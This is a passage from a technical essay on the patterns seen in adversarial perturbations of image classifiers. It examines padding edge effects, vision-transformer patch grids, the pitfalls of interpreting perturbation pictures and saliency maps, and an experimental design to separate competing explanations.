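| Zeros | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Replicate | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Reflect | 1, −1, 0, −1, 1 |
| Circular | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Each pixel in the middle of the row is multiplied by all three filter weights, which add up to zero, so its gradient is zero. With zero padding, the end pixels are multiplied by only two of the weights, so their gradient doesn't cancel. An attack on this score would therefore change only the ends of the row, although the layer applies the same filter everywhere.

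For each kind of padding, Gavrikov and Keuper trained ten ResNets with 3 by 3 filters. They attacked the networks with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size; FAB, which searches for a nearby adversarial example; and Square, which tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients. Under the l-infinity limit, they found anomalies in the outermost pixels or just inside them, where the filters reach the padding.

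When an l-infinity attack takes repeated steps, the size of the change varies from pixel to pixel. A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign moves all the way to the limit, but one whose gradient changes sign can end up anywhere within the limit.

Gavrikov and Keuper attribute the anomalies to padding, and their location supports this. Three other findings suggest that padding is not the whole explanation:

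- APGD, and to a lesser extent FAB, made larger changes at the edges, but Square made much smaller ones there. The networks were the same, so the attack determined whether the edges stood out as stronger or weaker.
- The distributions had mostly similar shapes for all four kinds of padding. The main exception was APGD with an l2 limit, which made larger changes at the edges only with reflect and replicate padding.
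- After adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, the anomalies under the l-infinity limit largely disappeared. The padding had not changed.

The similarity between padding types is the most surprising of these, since the single layer above has no edge effect with circular or replicate padding. In real photographs, however, circular padding places the left edge next to the right edge, creating an artificial seam that filters can respond to.

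Padding made a clearer difference when Gavrikov and Keuper used heat maps to estimate which regions influenced the network's decision. After l-infinity attacks with the larger budget, influence shifted towards the centre with zero padding and towards the edges with the other three types. So perturbations can have similar energy distributions in two networks but act through different regions.

Removing the padding would test its role more directly. Gavrikov and Keuper also trained networks without padding, but they report the networks' accuracy and not where the perturbations lie. Removing the padding with no other adjustment lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 90.3% to 87.2% and accuracy under the l2 version of APGD from 26.9% to 16.9%.

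The experiments used only CIFAR-10 and one type of network. The outermost ring of pixels makes up 12% of a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, but less than 2% of an image 224 pixels wide, so an anomaly of the same width would take up much less of the larger image.

### Grids and square blocks

An attack can hide or exaggerate the grid that strided layers leave in the gradient. Taking the sign of a gradient that alternates between 1.1 and 0.9 produces a uniform change, while a gradient that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 becomes a checkerboard at full strength.

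The square blocks that Benz and colleagues saw in their vision transformer's perturbation have a similar origin, since the transformer's first layer acts as a strided convolution. This layer turns each patch into a list of numbers, called its embedding:

zₖ = E·xₖ + pₖ

Here xₖ holds the pixels of patch k, the matrix E is the same for every patch, and pₖ is a position code that tells the later layers where the patch was. The patches never overlap, so if gₖ is the gradient of the score with respect to zₖ, the gradient at the patch's pixels is

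Eᵀ·gₖ

Each block of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the same patterns, the rows of E, with weights given by gₖ. Nothing in this formula makes the gradient continue smoothly from one patch to the next. The later layers exchange information between patches, but they work on embeddings rather than directly on pixels.

Suppose a row of four pixels forms two patches, and E reduces each patch to one number with the weights 2 and 1. If g is 1 for the left patch and −0.5 for the right one, the pixel gradient is

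2, 1, −1, −0.5

The shared weights give both blocks the same internal shape, and the largest jump is at the border between them.

The position codes can affect Eᵀ·gₖ only by changing gₖ. Without them, a standard vision transformer treats its patches as an unordered collection, so two patches with identical pixels have the same gₖ. All plain grey patches in the stripe images would then have identical gradient blocks, whereas position codes allow a grey patch near the stripe to have a different gradient from one in a corner. If the perturbation varies between grey patches, the cause must be the position codes or something in the attack, such as a random starting point.

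Weight sharing makes the blocks resemble one another, but the borders between them come from dividing the image into patches. When Caro and colleagues gave each patch its own weights, the shared patterns disappeared but the borders remained. The borders stay in the same places in the frame when an object moves, because the patch grid doesn't move with it.

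## What can a picture of a perturbation prove?

Anyone who sees stripes all over a perturbation and concludes that translation invariance caused them relies on four assumptions:

1. The picture shows the perturbation accurately.
2. Other images, and other networks of the same design, would give similar pictures.
3. The stripes come from the network and not from the attack or the training images.
4. Of all the network's properties, translation invariance is the one responsible.

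Benz and colleagues had two training images and a few pictures, and they claimed only a possible link. Each assumption needs its own check, and most of these checks require more than a closer look at the picture.

### What magnification and colour can hide

Most perturbations are too faint to see, so researchers increase their contrast before printing them. Park and colleagues clipped all values more than three standard deviations from zero and stretched the remaining range from black to white. For a perturbation with an l2 norm of 6.0, this multiplies the contrast by about 11. Because they did this to every picture, faint and strong perturbations come out with similar contrast, and readers can compare their patterns but not their strengths.

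The choice of scale can also decide whether a perturbation looks localised. For example, a perturbation of a 28 by 28 pixel image might change 100 pixels in the middle by 1 and the other 684 by 0.05, up and down in stripes. The middle holds 98% of the energy. If the largest change sets the scale, the stripes differ from mid-grey by only 6 of 255 steps and almost disappear. If the scale stops at 0.05, every pixel is black or white and stripes cover the picture.

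Some pictures show the size of each pixel's change but not its sign. One-pixel stripes that alternate between 0.1 and −0.1 then appear as a flat grey area, and a smooth wave with four cycles appears to have eight.

If software shrinks an image from 224 to 110 pixels wide by copying the nearest original pixel for each new one, one-pixel stripes turn into four broad bands. A large-scale pattern in a small figure may therefore come from the resizing.

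### Which pictures, and how many networks?

A figure usually has room for only a few examples, and how they are chosen matters most when there are many candidates. Park and colleagues printed a universal perturbation for each of their ten broad classes. For the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they say they hand-picked the classes with the most striking perturbations. If only 2% of the classes gave a recognisable picture, that would still be 20 pictures, enough to fill a page.

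Networks of the same design differ from one training run to the next because they start from different random weights. Suppose we rank networks by how repetitive their perturbations are, and architecture has no effect on the ranking. A convolutional network would still rank above a fully connected one half the time. With three of each, all the convolutional networks would rank above all the fully connected ones 1 time in 20, and with five of each, 1 time in 252. A stark contrast between two pictures is stronger evidence than a ranking alone, but we can only learn how much such pictures vary by training the networks repeatedly.

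### A drawing that looked convolutional

An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows how easily people infer a cause from a picture. The post *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks* included an illustration of non-robust features, which help a network classify images but which a small perturbation can alter so that the network misclassifies them. A reader commented that the illustration looked very much like the product of a convolutional network. The reader attributed this to small features and textures needing fewer layers, so that the network learns them faster and they crowd out larger ones.

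The post credits the illustration to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021). The paper describes its figure of such features as a sketch and a conceptual diagram, showing the kinds of pattern a network might respond to. So the reader was probably judging a drawing made to explain a hypothesis rather than a network's output.

The same reader then asked for the right control: the images that most strongly activate a fully connected network. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a look is typical of convolutional networks or of image classifiers in general. The comment's explanation also has nothing to do with translation invariance, so two people could agree that a texture seems convolutional but attribute it to different causes.

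### Looking meaningful and carrying information

People are good at spotting birds and faces, but a network may use information that looks like noise to us. Park and colleagues measured how much information perturbations carry, using a method from Ilyas and others. They gave each training image a random new class as its label and added a perturbation towards that class. For example, a photograph of a cat with a "bird" perturbation was labelled "bird". Because the new labels were random, only the perturbation connected an image to its label.

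They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. The table gives the accuracy, where guessing would reach 10%:

| Images and budget | Trained with ordinary perturbations | Trained with universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classes, l2 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, l-infinity | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

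Universal perturbations look far more meaningful to people, but the networks learned much less from them, reaching 23.2% accuracy. Park and colleagues put the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary data above 30%, even when its features stay random and it learns only how to combine them.

Accuracy also fell before recognisable shapes appeared. It had already dropped to 34.3% when each perturbation had to work on 16 images at once, while recognisable shapes needed about 64. The figures in the table are the best from several training settings, and the researchers kept the datasets the same size, so poor tuning or a shortage of images is unlikely to explain the gap.

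Springer and colleagues found the reverse case, in which perturbations that look like noise relate to visible shapes. They trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 images relabelled in the same way, with ordinary perturbations. They then tested it on images altered to retain only robust features, which survive small perturbations and are easier for people to recognise. The network classified 21% to 39% of these images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, where the visible object always pointed to a wrong class, accuracy was 11% to 32%. The perturbations had therefore taught the network something about visible patterns, although a person would not see those patterns in the perturbations.

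### Pictures from networks with random weights

Saliency maps are pictures that highlight the pixels most relevant to a network's decision. The simplest one is the input gradient, so research on their reliability is directly useful here. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed.

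Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same even when no trained weights were left. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network. The plain gradient and GradCAM, which works with the network's last feature maps, did change.

Two other methods multiply the gradient by the image or do something similar. A bird remained visible in their maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the rank correlation with the original map, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels, fell to zero almost at once when it took the signs into account. The bird's outline came from the photograph, so a person who looked only at that would have missed the change.

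In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels so that they no longer depended on the images, then trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Some maps for these networks still traced the digit in the image convincingly.

Later work has questioned how general these conclusions are. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test on them. The similarity scores also depend on the correlation measure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeated the randomisation test on a new kind of transformer and found the maps more similar by one measure than by another.

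These results show that a plausible picture is weak evidence of what a network has learned. They don't imply that perturbations are independent of the network, because attacks such as PGD follow the plain gradient, which passed both tests.

A pattern that survives randomisation of the weights would be informative for a claim about architecture. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a map can reflect a network's design without reflecting its weights. Their example is a single random 3 by 3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. This sum is constant in uniform areas and changes at edges, so the gradient map of an untrained convolutional network already shows outlines. The map of an untrained linear classifier with a separate weight for each pixel is white noise.

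Repetition might not need training either. Even a random filter amplifies some frequency more than the others, which produced the stripes on the ring of eight pixels. On a grey background, however, the ReLUs could all be active, which would make the perturbation flat, or all inactive, which would leave no gradient to follow. Attacking untrained networks would settle this. If the perturbations still repeated, stripes would not be evidence that a network had learned to recognise stripes anywhere in the image.

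*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this kind of check to other ways of explaining networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, with no correction for the large number of tests, found brain activity related to the people's emotions. The paper collects similar false findings from networks with random weights and recommends comparing every result with controls, such as untrained networks, shuffled labels or partly trained networks.

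### Different causes, the same stripes

If several incompatible explanations fit a pattern equally well, more networks and better pictures would not show which one is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability. In this case, strides can also leave a regular grid, and a linear network with full-width filters can learn weights that repeat around the whole image even though it misclassifies a shifted edge.

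Repeated patterns can appear in a network's weights without any convolution. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* describes a fully connected network with 100 units that learned to tell coarse random textures from finer ones, in 28-by-28-pixel images where every position was statistically alike. Only about half of the units became local, while the others developed waves that ran across the whole image. When the images had the same average correlations between pixels but no sharp edges, all the units developed waves. The experiment did not include an attack, but an input gradient made of such weights could well look repetitive.

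A pattern that two explanations both predict is weak evidence for one over the other. Suppose, for example, that repeated stripes would appear in 90% of cases if translation invariance were the cause and in 80% if a rival explanation were correct. Seeing stripes would then raise the odds in favour of translation invariance by a factor of only 90/80, or 1.125. If the rival explanation predicted stripes in only 10% of cases, the factor would be 9. A useful experiment therefore has to create conditions in which the explanations make clearly different predictions.

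### Measuring spread and repetition

The participation ratio measures how many pixels share a perturbation's energy:

(Σ δᵢ²)² / Σ δᵢ⁴

The ratio is 1 if only one pixel changes and equals the number of pixels, d, if all change by the same amount. The 28 by 28 pixel example with faint stripes has a ratio of 103 out of a possible 784, however it is displayed. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* used the reciprocal of this ratio to confirm which units had become local.

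The ratio ignores where the pixels are, so 100 scattered pixels count the same as 100 adjacent ones. To detect a compact region, we also need a measure that uses distance, like the one *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) applies to pruned fully connected networks. The paper counts how often two pixels with surviving connections lie at each distance from one another, and measures locality by the spread of these distances.

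Autocorrelation detects repetition. It compares a perturbation with a copy of itself that has moved by s pixels, with wrap-around at the edges:

A(s) = Σ δᵢ δᵢ₊ₛ / Σ δᵢ²

The normalized autocorrelation of a perturbation is 1 at zero shift. If a pattern repeats every P pixels, the autocorrelation returns to 1 at shifts of P, 2P and so on. If the repeated part holds 30% of the energy and the rest is noise, these peaks reach about 0.3. A uniform change gives 1 at every shift, so we identify repetition by values that fall and then rise again.

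Autocorrelation misses irregular repetition. If eight identical shapes are spaced irregularly, each shift lines up only one pair, which produces many small peaks of about 1/8. Universal perturbations have similar textures at irregular positions, so a low autocorrelation would not rule out repeated features.

The Fourier spectrum contains the same information as the autocorrelation in another form, but makes single waves easier to find. We can also apply the participation ratio to the spectrum by replacing δᵢ with the strength of each frequency, which tells us how many frequencies share the energy. The table gives the results for images of 224 by 224 pixels:

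| Perturbation | Participation ratio, pixels | Participation ratio, frequencies | Autocorrelation peak away from zero shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One changed pixel | 1 | 50,176 | None |
| One stripe, 28 pixels wide | 6,272 | 12 | None |
| Light and dark stripes, each 28 pixels wide | 50,176 | 3 | 1 |
| Light and dark stripes, each 1 pixel wide | 50,176 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform darkening | 50,176 | 1 | None |
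| Random noise (normally distributed) | About 16,700 | About 25,100 | Close to 0 |

No single column separates all the cases. Uniform darkening and fine stripes match on both participation ratios and differ only in autocorrelation. Noise is spread over both pixels and frequencies.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A decisive version of the stripe experiment would start from one convolutional network and change one thing at a time. The images could be 64 by 64 pixels, with stripes of equal width so that the class can't be inferred from brightness. The baseline network would have three layers of 3 by 3 filters with ReLUs, a stride of 1, circular padding and global average pooling. This design would make the network exactly translation invariant and rule out strides as the cause of any grid pattern in the perturbation.

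Each attack would look for the perturbation with the smallest l2 norm, starting from a little random noise that is the same for every network. Without that noise, an attack that follows the gradient could not add horizontal stripes to a vertical stripe.

Three explanations of the repetition make different predictions. The first is that perturbations repeat whenever a network recognises a feature wherever it appears. The second adds that the network must also sum evidence over positions. The third is that repetition comes from how shared weights affect training, whether or not the trained network is translation invariant.

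| Change to the baseline | Recognising features anywhere | Summing over positions | Shared weights in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global max pooling instead of averaging | Repetition stays | Repetition disappears | Repetition stays |
| Fully connected last layer, centred stripes | Disappears | Weakens where the last layer has small weights | Stays |
| Separate filters at each position, centred stripes | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
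| Separate filters at each position, stripes in random positions | Returns | Returns | Stays absent |

Global max pooling is the clearest test of the first two explanations, because it removes the summing but keeps the invariance. If summing is the cause, the perturbation should be one short piece of horizontal stripe, and its position should change with the starting noise. The third explanation should be tested on a second set of networks with filters as wide as the image because, according to theory, shared weights affect training only weakly when filters are small.

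For the last row, we need to check that the training worked. If the locally connected network doesn't recognise shifted stripes, we can't conclude anything from the absence of repetition. We can test this with the shift consistency score of Singla and colleagues. A fully connected network should also be trained separately on centred and on shifted stripes, to find out whether data alone can make its perturbation repeat.

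Replacing circular padding with zeros tests for edge effects. In a network with three layers of 3 by 3 filters, the padding can directly alter the gradient only in the outer six pixels. A change confined to that border would suggest that padding caused it, while stripes across the middle must have another cause.

Changing the attack's norm requires no retraining. Moving from l1 to l2 to l-infinity should raise the participation ratio for every network. In a fully connected network trained on centred stripes, random weights left over from initialization should then add noise outside the centre, but no new autocorrelation peak. If a new peak did appear, the attack or the data would be producing repetition without shared weights.

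These changes give seven comparisons with the baseline: the four in the table, the two fully connected networks and the zero padding. With three measures each, that makes 21 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance even if none of the changes had an effect, so a simple correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/21, or 0.24%. If two groups of networks don't overlap at all, six training runs per group are enough to meet this threshold. Real groups will probably overlap, so 20 runs per group would be a more sensible minimum.

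Comparing a trained network with random ones takes more draws. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 random draws can bring the p-value of a single test below 5%, but correcting for 21 tests requires at least 419 draws. That is feasible for networks this small. The experiment should also include other pairs of images, such as stripes of different widths and positions, because more training runs on the same two images can't show whether the result holds for others.

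A last test would check whether the repeated part of a perturbation is what fools the network. If the autocorrelation has a peak at P pixels and the image width is a multiple of P, averaging the perturbation over all shifts by multiples of P keeps the repeated part and removes most of the rest. Researchers could then add the repeated part and the remainder to the image separately, scaled to the same norm. If the remainder alone worked just as well, the stripes would not be the reason the perturbation succeeds, even though they are its most visible part.
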